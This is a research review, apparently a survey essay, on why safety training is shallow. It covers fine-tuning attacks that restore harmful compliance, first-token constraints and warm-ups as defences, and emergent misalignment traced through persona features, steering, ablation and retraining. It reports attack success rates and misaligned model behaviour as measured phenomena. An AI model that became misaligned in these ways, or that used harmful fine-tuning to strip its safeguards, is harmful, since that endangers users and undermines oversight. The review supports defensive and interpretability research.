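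After training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama's attack success rate was 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6% with the constraint. For Gemma, the constraint lowered it from 81.6% to 1.9%. Llama could still learn harmless tasks under the constraint. It scored 50.1 on dialogue summaries, compared with 51.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 98.5 on database queries, compared with 99.1. The drop was larger on school mathematics, where accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4%, losing about a quarter of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

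These large effects show that learning the later parts of harmful answers does little damage if the opening stays much as it was, but not that large gradients cause the damage. Since w is 1 at the first step, the constraint leaves the large initial gradients unchanged. It reduces drift in the opening tokens' probabilities by limiting what the model learns from those tokens, so it can affect the outcome other than through gradient size. With harmful examples, the constraint keeps the model from learning how to begin a harmful answer, and beginning one is very close to the failure itself. Runs on such data also can't be compared at equal task performance, because giving harmful answers is the task.

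### What the appendix adds

Because the constraint does nothing at the first step, a few early updates could break safety before it takes hold. The researchers therefore added a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. In their main results only the constrained runs had a warm-up, so the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning changes two things at once. The appendix separates them for Llama:

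| Fine-tuning data | Neither | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

On harmful examples, the constraint prevents most of the damage. On dialogue summaries, the warm-up alone prevents nearly all of it, and the constraint alone has almost no effect. The drop from 23.4% to 3.2% in the main results is therefore very weak evidence about the first few tokens. The fair comparison is between 3.8% with the warm-up alone and 3.2% with both, and the 3.2% figure had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across three runs.

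This complicates the explanation of why harmless data damage safety. Qi and colleagues found large gradients on the first tokens here too. Llama had learned to open with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the answers in these datasets start directly. Qi and colleagues suggest that the resulting large updates also disturb the openings of refusals. As evidence, they note that the attack success rate had reached 22.1% after ten training steps on the summaries and was only 25.5% after more than 600.

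The success of the warm-up fits the idea that the early steps are too large, but a warm-up shrinks the updates from every token, so its success doesn't show that the opening tokens are responsible. The optimiser could also make the early steps too large. The experiments used AdamW, a close relative of Adam. At the first step, Adam's running averages of the gradient (m) and its square (v) contain only one gradient, so m/√v is either 1 or −1, and almost every weight moves by the full learning rate however small its gradient is. Without a warm-up, the first steps would be large even if no token had an unusually large gradient. Gradients on the opening tokens could still influence the direction of those steps, but nobody has shown that this influence harms refusals.

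Another set of runs varied the strength of the constraint. The first column of figures gives the attack success rate after training on harmful examples, and the others give performance after training on each harmless task:

| Strength β | Harmful examples | Summaries | Queries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong on the first five tokens, 0.1 after | 4.6% | 50.1 | 98.5 | 37.4 |
| 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 51.7 | 99.1 | 39.4 |
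| 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 49.8 | 98.6 | 34.8 |
| 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 42.5 | 92.6 | 2.1 |

A moderate constraint on every token did nearly as well as one concentrated on the opening, but it did worse on two other kinds of harmful data, with attack success rates of 17.1% instead of 8.1% and 24.3% instead of 10.9%. Concentrating the constraint therefore seems to help, but the table doesn't show that the focus has to be on the first five tokens. It has no run with a weak constraint on those five tokens and a strong one on the rest. If a model trained that way also stayed safe, an explanation in terms of the first five tokens would be too narrow by Yablo's proportionality criterion. If it failed as it does under ordinary fine-tuning, that explanation would have much stronger support.

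### Two results that fit less well

If fine-tuning is dangerous because safety training is shallow, deeper training should help. Qi and colleagues trained Llama further on 256 examples that taught it to return to a refusal after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. As they intended, the model diverged more from the base model on later tokens. Across eight tests that attacked the finished model, failure rates ranged from 36.5% to 84.3% without the extra training and from 1.0% to 19.0% with it. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the attack success rate was 23.4% without the extra training and 2.1% with it.

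Fine-tuning the deeper model on the harmful examples still raised its attack success rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model. The deeper model was no longer shallow by the paper's own measure, but it lost most of its safety. Shallowness may therefore make this failure quicker or more complete, but it can't be necessary for the failure to happen. The improvement might not be due to depth either, because the deeper model had also seen more safety examples. A model with the same amount of extra training on ordinary refusals would have been a useful control.

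In the divergence plot, Gemma's safety training is as concentrated on the opening tokens as Llama's, yet harmless fine-tuning barely affected its safety. Shallowness alone therefore doesn't predict which models harmless data will damage. One possible reason for the difference is that the researchers fine-tuned Gemma with a learning rate a quarter of Llama's, and the warm-up results show how much Llama's safety depended on small early steps. They plotted gradients only for Llama, so we can't tell whether Gemma's opening tokens had large gradients too.

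### Deriving the concentration

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why safety training would concentrate on the opening of an answer. It starts from "autoregressive consistency", a language model's tendency to continue an answer the way it began. Formally, the paper assumes that for any small number ε there is some position after which the base model gives every next token of the answer a probability above 1 − ε.

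The derivation has three steps:

1. A model turns raw scores into probabilities. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores hardly affect it. The squared size of this sensitivity is below 2ε.
2. The weights influence the probabilities only through the scores, so late tokens contribute very little to the gradient.
3. A training step therefore leaves the late probabilities almost unchanged. They are still close to 1, so the same argument applies to the next step, and so on for as long as the total movement of the weights stays small.

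The late part of the answer therefore ends up close to the base model's. The theorem assumes that the model learns to refuse in the early part.

To check the assumption, Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests that each had a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. They call this a soft analogue of the assumption, and note that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do equally well. That is fair, but the theorem needs higher probabilities. With ε at 0.5, it bounds the squared sensitivity by 1, which rules nothing out because the squared sensitivity is below 1 for any probabilities.

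The earlier formula for a two-token vocabulary, √2 × (1 − p), gives a gradient on the scores with a length of 1.27 for a token with probability 0.1, 0.71 at 0.5, and only 0.014 at 0.99. Late tokens also far outnumber early ones. One refusal that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long. If its first five tokens each had a probability of 0.1 and the rest 0.5, and all the gradients were at right angles to each other, the first five would add up to a length of 2.8 and the other 320 to 12.6. The later tokens together can therefore have more influence on the weights even when an early token has the largest gradient.

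An average of 0.5 may also come from a mixture in which about half the tokens are nearly certain and the rest are unpredictable. The large gradients would then fall on the unpredictable tokens, wherever they appeared. The opening would stand out because whether to refuse is especially unpredictable for a base model, and position would only be a proxy for unpredictability. So far this is only a possible explanation, but it is useful because it replaces "early" with a property researchers can measure at every token.

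Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers another explanation, proving that the training signal concentrates on the positions where harm is decided and vanishes beyond them. This makes intuitive sense for training that scores whole answers, because once the verdict is settled, changing later tokens can't improve the score. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the concentration to the structure of language models in general. Early tokens have shorter chains of computation behind them, and they also influence every later prediction, so they collect gradient from many terms of the loss. This accumulation across terms can't explain the gradients that Qi and colleagues plotted, because each of those came from the loss on a single token.

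The first few tokens of an ordinary refusal are also the hardest to predict and the ones that determine whether the answer will be harmful. Separating these properties requires a model that decides later. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes one that assesses a request, decides, and then replies. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. Overwriting the decision also changed the safety of the reply in both directions, so the decision influenced the reply. In this model, at least, the divergence was tied to the decision rather than to the start of the answer.

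The concentration in early tokens also appears outside safety. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues truncated the answers in preference datasets at various points and retrained models on what was left. They found that the signal that distinguishes better answers from worse ones is often in the early tokens. If so, models may learn shallow refusals for the same reason that they learn other preferences from the start of an answer.

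### Is depth the right variable?

Lyu and colleagues also argue that deeper safety training aims at the wrong target. If a model tends to continue whatever it has begun, it should be vulnerable wherever a harmful passage starts, however long it has been refusing. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways and tested each version with attacks at the start of an answer and at later points. The ranges cover four levels of difficulty:

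| Extra safety training | Failures at the start | Failures at later points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Refusing after a harmful opening | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
| Returning to refusal from points throughout the answer | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

The top row provides much of the control that the original study of deeper training lacked. Adding more ordinary refusals did not make the model robust, so the benefit came from what the examples taught. The middle row, a version of the deeper training, supports the argument about depth. This model was fairly robust at the start of an answer but failed considerably more often later. The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, though the gap at the start was less consistent.

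"Able to recover from any point" therefore describes a safe model better than "deep" does. Some of the advantage in the bottom row may come from harder examples, because that training also selected the point in each example where the model was most inclined to continue harmfully. None of these tests involved further fine-tuning, so they don't show whether a model that can recover from any point would stay safe after fine-tuning on harmful data.

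### Choosing tokens by identity

A constraint can also select tokens by identity rather than position. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the safety-trained and base versions of Qwen2.5-7B on safe answers to harmful questions. They picked the 50 vocabulary entries whose average probability across all positions increased most with safety training. The top ten include "cannot" and "assistant", but also "or", "but" and a comma.

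Boosting the 50 safety tokens in Qwen2.5-7B cut its failure rate on harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting 50 random tokens left it at 35.0%. Blocking the safety tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%. Boosting these tokens is evidently enough to produce refusals, but the model can mostly refuse without them. A strong boost might also produce nonsense that a judge would count as safe, and the experiment didn't measure fluency.

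For fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues added a penalty on divergence from the original model. They tested it on news classification data of which 10% was harmful, adding one component at a time. The last three columns are attack success rates on standard sets of harmful requests:

| Penalty | Task accuracy | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 36.7% | 35.0% | 73.0% |
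| Safety tokens only | 88.5% | 25.9% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| Plus weights for importance | 89.2% | 18.9% | 23.5% | 51.5% |
| Plus a reference that ignores the request | 88.7% | 6.7% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Plus emphasis on early positions | 89.1% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 13.5% |

Constraining only the safety tokens worked better than constraining the whole vocabulary on all three tests, with about the same accuracy. The improvement was modest and might partly reflect a difference in strength, because the same coefficient may not constrain 50 tokens as strongly as a whole vocabulary. The largest gain came from changing the probabilities that the penalty pulls the model towards. A harmful request and answer can weaken the original model's tendency to refuse, so the researchers mixed in the probabilities that model gives when it can't see the request. Concentrating this correction on early positions improved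 one result slightly and worsened the other two, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that early positions matter in themselves.

A token's identity is still confounded with its position, because words like "cannot" tend to come early in a refusal. One could separate their effects by constraining safety tokens only after the fifth position in some runs, and only non-safety tokens within the first five positions in others. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues made this comparison.

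Wang and colleagues also tried the constraint on the first five tokens with newer models, fine-tuning them on school mathematics mixed with 10% harmful data. The HarmBench results were much less impressive than the original ones:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | First-five-token constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.0% | 42.5% |
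| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.0% | 34.5% |

Qwen did badly in both respects. With the constraint, its accuracy in mathematics was 56.0%, no better than before fine-tuning, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 81.7%. The safety result depends on the test, however, since on StrongREJECT the constraint lowered Qwen's attack success rate from 71.3% to 10.9%. These runs also used LoRA and much smaller batches, and the description of the set-up doesn't mention a warm-up. In the original experiments, the attack success rate was 4.6% with a warm-up and 29.1% without one. The Qwen runs are therefore not a close replication, but they do suggest that the relation between early drift and lost safety is less consistent than it appeared from the first two models.

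### Reading depth from a divergence plot

Researchers still often plot KL divergence by token position to show how deep a model's safety goes. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (November 2026) did this for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Their method trains these models to assess a request's safety as they think. Divergence from the base model was high throughout the answers on safety data and low on general tasks, and they interpret this as a deep and persistent change.

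The low divergence on general tasks is reasonable evidence that the training left other abilities mostly alone. The high divergence on safety data is harder to interpret, because the method teaches the model a fixed pattern of assessing, identifying, justifying, refusing and redirecting. A new format like this raises the divergence at every position, even if the decision to refuse depends on only a few tokens. Sun and colleagues report strong results against several attacks, but they did not intervene at different depths to see where the refusal could be overturned. *ShallowDefend* uses the same kind of plot to argue that safety has moved to the decision, but also supports this claim by changing the decision.

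A plot also depends on the text used to compare the models. If the text is a refusal, both models may agree from the sixth token onwards because both can predict how refusals continue. This agreement doesn't show how the safety-trained model would continue a harmful answer.

A steep peak can also mislead, because small divergences over the rest of a long answer can add up to more than the peak. When the first model in the comparison writes the answers, the average divergences at each position add up to the divergence between the two models' whole answers. Suppose each of the first five tokens has a divergence of 1, and each of the next 320 has 0.05. The plot would have a steep peak and a tail close to zero, but the peak would contribute 5 to the total and the tail 16. Qi and colleagues conclude from their plot that most of safety training's divergence "budget" goes to the first few tokens.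 Showing this would require adding up the divergences across positions on answers from the safety-trained model itself, but they used harmful answers from another model.

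## What do ablations in the finished model show about training?

A divergence plot shows where two models differ, but not which differences matter. To find out, researchers change a finished model's internal states while it runs, without changing its weights. They have found states that control emergent misalignment very effectively, but tracing such a state to the training that produced it is much harder.

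### Three ways to change an internal state

At every token, each layer of a language model passes on a vector h of several thousand numbers, called activations. The dot product h·d measures how far h extends in the direction of a unit vector d.

Ablation removes a component. For a single neuron, researchers replace its output with zero or with its average over ordinary text. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that zero is generally a poor choice unless it is the component's normal resting value. To ablate a direction, they subtract the part of h that lies along it:

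new h = h − (h·d) × d

If h is (2, 1) and d is (0.6, 0.8), the extent of h along d is 2. The new h is (0.8, −0.6), whose extent along d is 0.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction, so the new h is h + αd. If the extent is 2, an α of 3 raises it to 5 and an α of −3 lowers it to −1. Steering away from a direction can therefore push the extent below zero, to values the model may never reach without steering.

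Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In Mueller's example, a model should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". Researchers run the model on "The managers" and record one component's activation. They then run it on "The manager", replacing that component's activation with the recorded one. Suppose the score for "are" minus the score for "is" was −4 in the singular run and 4 in the plural run. If the patch moves the singular run's value from −4 to 0, it has transferred half of the difference between the two runs.

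If ablating a component stops a behaviour, the component is necessary for it. If steering along a direction produces the behaviour in a model that lacked it, adding that direction is sufficient. Patching can test sufficiency by copying a state from a misaligned model into an aligned one, or necessity by copying the aligned state into the misaligned model. These results may not hold for other requests or if the rest of the model changes. Joshi and colleagues warn that even if changing a state changes refusal, the state may not be *the* refusal mechanism, and the change may not work against new attacks.

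### Persona features

The best-known experiments of this kind on emergent misalignment come from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025; later version published by ICLR in 2026), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They trained it on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. Its dictionary had 2.1 million directions, or features, with 64 active on each token.

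They searched for features that control misalignment in three steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o and nine misaligned fine-tuned versions of it on 44 prompts, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
3. They tried each of these at 15 strengths, chose the strongest that left at most 10% of answers incoherent, and ended up with ten features.

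The most powerful feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so OpenAI called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that steering away almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

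The toxic persona feature comes close to being the single internal state that a "persona" explanation requires, but it doesn't control every kind of misbehaviour. Steering towards it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering towards a sarcasm feature did produce them. Wang and colleagues also found that no single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

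Fine-tuning also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, studied the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. The one that fell furthest is normally most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, while keeping incoherent answers under 1%. Yet many of the features that best restored alignment when raised caused little misalignment when the researchers lowered them in the original model.

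Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which gave misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, and compared the result with a version trained on good advice. They chose about 30 candidate features per model for their apparent meaning, and a fifth of these could cause misalignment. As a control, they steered with 50 random features per model, drawn from the same pool of the 200 features that had shifted most. In three of the models, the chosen features caused misalignment in 2.2% to 4.6% of answers on average, compared with 0.06% to 0.20% for the random ones. The size of a feature's shift during fine-tuning didn't predict how strongly it could cause misalignment, so the largest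 internal changes aren't necessarily the important ones.

Steering with the strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, raised misalignment to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. That figure may overstate the feature's importance, because steering may have pushed it beyond any level that fine-tuning produces, as with the overstimulated neuron in the roundworm. Suppression is a useful check, but the results were mixed. One feature in Gemma 2 reduced misalignment to about 1% in all three domains, but the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to suppress it across domains. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry in an artificial task, where subtracting a misalignment-inducing direction from a misaligned model only reduced misalignment from 42% to 32%.

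### A shared misalignment direction

Researchers can also find a controlling direction without a sparse autoencoder, by averaging the difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) used this method on models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the results. The directions from different models had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. In one model, ablating the layer-24 direction at every layer cut misalignment from 17% to 0.25%, while ablating it only at layer 24 cut misalignment to 4%. Ablating the same direction removed 78% and 90% of the misalignment in two models trained on other data.

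This is strong evidence that the fine-tuned models misbehave through something they share. But they all started from the same released model, so the result doesn't show that unrelated models would develop the same direction. They were also all fine-tuned with LoRA, and updating all the weights might have had a different effect.

### One direction, many possible histories

These experiments support an explanation of what inside the finished model causes misalignment, but not of how training produced it, because several training histories could have led to the same internal state. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, whether they had trained it on insecure code or on bad advice about health, law or cars. A developer who found the feature active could suppress it but wouldn't know which data to remove.

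A successful repair doesn't even show that training changed the part being repaired. The earlier model of refusal refuses a harmful request if w is greater than b. Suppose fine-tuning raised b from 1 to 3 and left w at 2. Setting w to 4 would restore refusals, even though fine-tuning didn't change w. Similarly, in the OpenAI results, lowering the toxic persona feature and raising the assistant feature both make misaligned models safer, so neither repair by itself identifies the change that caused the misalignment.

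A direction in the activations may also differ from the direction in which training moved the weights. In Soligo and colleagues' experiments, the cosine similarity between the misalignment direction and a small adapter's contribution to the activations was only 0.04. Removing the misalignment direction from that contribution reduced misalignment from 17% to 13%, far less than removing it from the activations at every layer. Later layers can convert a change in one direction into a change in another, so training may not have introduced misalignment where it is easiest to see and remove.

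Knowing what activates a feature also isn't enough to identify which data would produce the failure. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated their misalignment features, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did.

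Wang and colleagues acknowledge that how fine-tuning activates the toxic persona feature is "unclear", but one of their tests offers a partial link to training. Steering the original model towards the feature lowered its loss on all the incorrect-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the correct ones. Strengthening the feature is therefore one way for gradient descent to lower the loss when the advice is bad. But many other internal changes would presumably lower it too, and the test doesn't show why training would favour this one.

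### Following the feature through training

Researchers could connect the two explanations by saving checkpoints and measuring the feature at each. If the feature's growth causes the misalignment, the growth should come first, and suppressing the feature at an early checkpoint should delay or prevent the change in behaviour. Wang and colleagues made a related comparison across datasets with different shares of bad examples. The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the examples were bad, while measured misalignment was still 0%. Misalignment appeared when the share reached between 25% and 75%, depending on the topic. This fits the feature growing first, though the pass-or-fail test of behaviour may again have registered the change late.

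Blocking the feature's growth is a stronger test. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice and found 20 features in layer 20 that could both cause and repair misalignment. They then retrained the original model with a penalty on moving these features in the harmful direction. For example, if the activation of a feature that promotes misalignment rises from 1.0 in the original model to 1.5 in the new one, the penalty is 0.5², or 0.25, times a chosen strength. If the activation falls to 0.6, there is no penalty.

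Ordinary fine-tuning produced 40% misalignment on test prompts that were not used to choose the features. A moderate penalty on those features lowered this to 21% with almost no increase in incoherent answers. A very strong penalty lowered it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed near its original level. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because they had changed most, worked only partly or not at all.

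The models still learned their task of giving bad financial advice, which largely rules out that the penalty prevented misalignment by preventing learning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning produces much of the misalignment by strengthening these features. It doesn't show what in the data strengthened them or whether the size of the gradients mattered.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. It also returned when they froze the later layers, so its return didn't require changes in those layers. Copying the original model's layer-20 state into the misaligned model as it wrote each token eliminated the misalignment. They then found more features in layer 20 that could control misalignment, and penalising these along with the original 20 features kept it lower. The original features were therefore a main route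 to misalignment in a short run, but training could also produce it through others.

Nadaf tried a stricter version with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, finding the directions before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and the differences in its activations defined a small set of "persona" directions. Adding these directions to the untouched model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Nadaf also removed them at different points:

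| What Nadaf removed the directions from | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% misaligned | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with random directions removed |
| Weight gradients, throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7% without removal |
| Activations, after fine-tuning | Misalignment fell by 36% | Rose by 1.6% with random directions removed |

The directions seem to matter much more while misalignment forms than afterwards. But unlike Ustaomeroglu and Qu's models, the model that avoided misalignment also failed to learn its narrow task of giving bad advice. Its score on the task fell from 0.902 to 0, so removing the directions may have prevented misalignment by stopping the model from playing any bad character.

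The gradient result is a reason for caution about training-dynamics explanations, because even if a direction in the activations controls misalignment, blocking the part of the gradient that points the same way may have no effect. The gradient and activation experiments aren't exactly comparable, because the gradient experiment trained fewer weight matrices.

### Backups and broken chains

Ablation can miss a cause when several components would each be enough to produce the effect, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose a model gives a malicious answer if either of two features is above 0.5, and both are at 1. The answer stays malicious if only one is ablated, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. Ablating both would reveal the mistake, but even 1,000 candidate features make 499,500 pairs to test. Mueller argues that interpretability research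 will systematically miss such causes. Redundant components could also explain why Nadaf's removal after training left most of the misalignment in place, though the removal may just have been too weak.

Also, even when A causes B and B causes C, A may not cause C. Mueller borrows an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder didn't cause the survival, since the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Similarly, when a model refuses a harmful request, the request causes the refusal and the refusal keeps the answer harmless, but a harmless request would have received a harmless answer too.

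Large gradients may not have caused the misbehaviour even if one experiment shows that they strengthen a feature and another shows that the feature causes misbehaviour, because they might also have strengthened something that counteracts the feature. Researchers have to change the gradients and measure the final behaviour, as well as test each link. Mueller expects causal chains inside a network to be reliable mainly where everything passes through one bottleneck, such as the complete state of a layer.

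### Several circuits that pass the same tests

A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly performs a particular task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) whether the usual tests identify only one circuit and only one explanation of what it computes. They trained networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. We can compute XOR as "either input but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These procedures use different intermediate steps but always give the same answer.

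Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. They also tested two candidate algorithms by changing the network's internal states and checking whether it responded as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and each matched several different sets of neurons.

They suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it only has to predict or control behaviour. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to suppress misalignment in one model, but less so for an explanation of training, because different circuits imply different accounts of what training had to produce. Larger models might allow fewer alternative circuits, but nobody can check every circuit in them.

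### Finding a component and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) also found that the location of a fact in a model didn't predict where editing could change it. They located facts with a form of patching that finds the layers whose states matter most when the model recalls a fact. Patching tests which states carry the fact in an ordinary run, while editing tests where a change to the weights can override it. Fine-tuning also changes weights, so the layer that controls a refusal needn't be the one that fine-tuning altered.

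Nadaf's attempts to repair misaligned models by editing their weights also failed. In one, Nadaf subtracted the persona component from the weight change that fine-tuning had made. That component was only 0.3% of the change, and removing it didn't reduce misalignment. In another, Nadaf edited the weights so that they could no longer write along the persona directions. Adding the directions back by steering revived the misalignment as strongly as in an unedited model, and about 97% of the persona signal had re-formed in the space the edit was meant to clear. Nadaf based these results on changes in the probabilities of fixed answers rather than on judgments of new ones. The edits also all used the same method of translating activation directions into weights, and another method might work better.

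### Stating and measuring the effect

Some of these problems are easier to see when researchers state what they are estimating. Joshi and colleagues propose specifying this quantity for every interpretability claim, along with the kind of intervention it refers to and the rival explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. "This feature controls misalignment" could mean the highest misalignment rate that steering can reach with 10% incoherence, which is what the 62% for Gemma measures. It could also mean the fall in misalignment when researchers return the feature to its level before fine-tuning. For a claim about training, the relevant quantity is the difference in final misalignment between runs in which the feature can grow and runs in which it can't.

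Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes statistical guarantees for these estimates. For a score between 0 and 1, averaged over n independent tests fixed in advance, the true average lies within

√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the measured one with at least 95% confidence. Vetter and colleagues judged 240 answers per model, which gives a margin of 8.8 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because these were 30 answers to each of eight questions, and answers to the same question tend to be alike. Getting the margin down to 5 points would take 738 independent tests.

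This formula is too optimistic when researchers check results as they come in and stop once the effect looks convincing, as they often do. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often someone checks. The simplest version widens the margin at 240 tests to 17.8 points, but a version that adapts to the variability of the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that look likely to fail, as long as they weight the results to correct for this. The guarantee applies only to the chosen quantity, so even a very precise estimate of what steering does to a finished model does not measure the effect of training.

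## What does retraining under a controlled change show?

Measuring an effect of training usually requires retraining the model. In controlled retraining, researchers repeat a run with the same starting model, data and settings, change one feature of the process, and compare the finished models. The constraint on the first five tokens and Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty on misalignment features were both experiments of this kind.

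The clearest model of the method comes from outside safety, in the BERT experiments that Saphra retells in her parable. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, controlled how far BERT's attention heads specialised in grammatical relations by adding a term to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of the strongest attention weights between grammatically connected words)

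A positive λ suppresses the specialisation and a negative one promotes it. They trained three models with different seeds for each setting, and after 100,000 steps the averages were:

| Specialisation | Loss (lower is better) | Grammar test | General language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
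| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

Suppression lowered the grammar score, but it also made the model worse in general, so the drop in grammar might be a side effect of that. The promoted models are evidence against this, because they kept the ordinary grammar score even though their loss was much worse still. Another worry is that the penalty limits attention between connected words regardless of what the model would have used it for. Penalising attention between unconnected words that are equally far apart would be a good comparison.

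The timing of the suppression also mattered. Brief suppression helped slightly, though the advantage faded with longer training. Prolonged suppression stopped the specialisation from appearing abruptly. Lifting the penalty in the middle of an early transition, at around 6,000 steps, produced the worst models. Ablating parts of a finished model could not have revealed these effects. Chen and colleagues add that removing a part from a finished network may break it only because the other parts have become entangled with that part.

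### Holding activations fixed

A penalty only pushes a structure in one direction. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) instead set chosen activations to fixed patterns at every training step, which they call clamping. Clamping comes closer to meeting Woodward's first condition, that the intervention alone sets the variable.

Singh and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on a task that needs induction heads, which are attention heads that attend to the "B" after an earlier "A" when "A" appears again. Each network saw two labelled images and had to label a third from the same class as one of them. The labels were random each time, so memorising them did not help. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time, then jumped to nearly 100%.

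A simplified version of their toy model shows how such a jump can happen. Suppose training has to make the product of three numbers, a, b and c, equal 1, with a loss of (1 − abc)²/2. The gradient for a is then −(1 − abc) × bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the gradient is about −0.01, so a hardly changes. If a researcher clamps b and c at 1, with a still at 0.1, the gradient is −0.9. Without the clamp, each number grows slowly until the others have grown too.

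Singh and colleagues clamped different parts of the real network and found three components that interact in this way. One carries information forward from the previous token, one matches the third image to an earlier one, and one copies the label to the output. Using more image classes delayed the jump in accuracy by slowing the matching, while using more possible labels delayed the same jump by slowing the copying. The clamped networks had an unusual advantage, however, because they received perfect versions of the other components from the first step.

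The same study shows how retraining can mislead. Its networks had eight heads in the second layer. Removing the strongest head from a finished network lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, although that head alone could reach 98%. When the researchers trained new networks with only one of the eight heads active, every head learned the task, though more slowly. So a network retrained without its usual head may succeed because another head takes over, even if the ordinary run relied mainly on the usual head. In a safety experiment, if misalignment still develops when researchers block one route, that doesn't show that ordinary training used a different route.

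### Why does misalignment spread?

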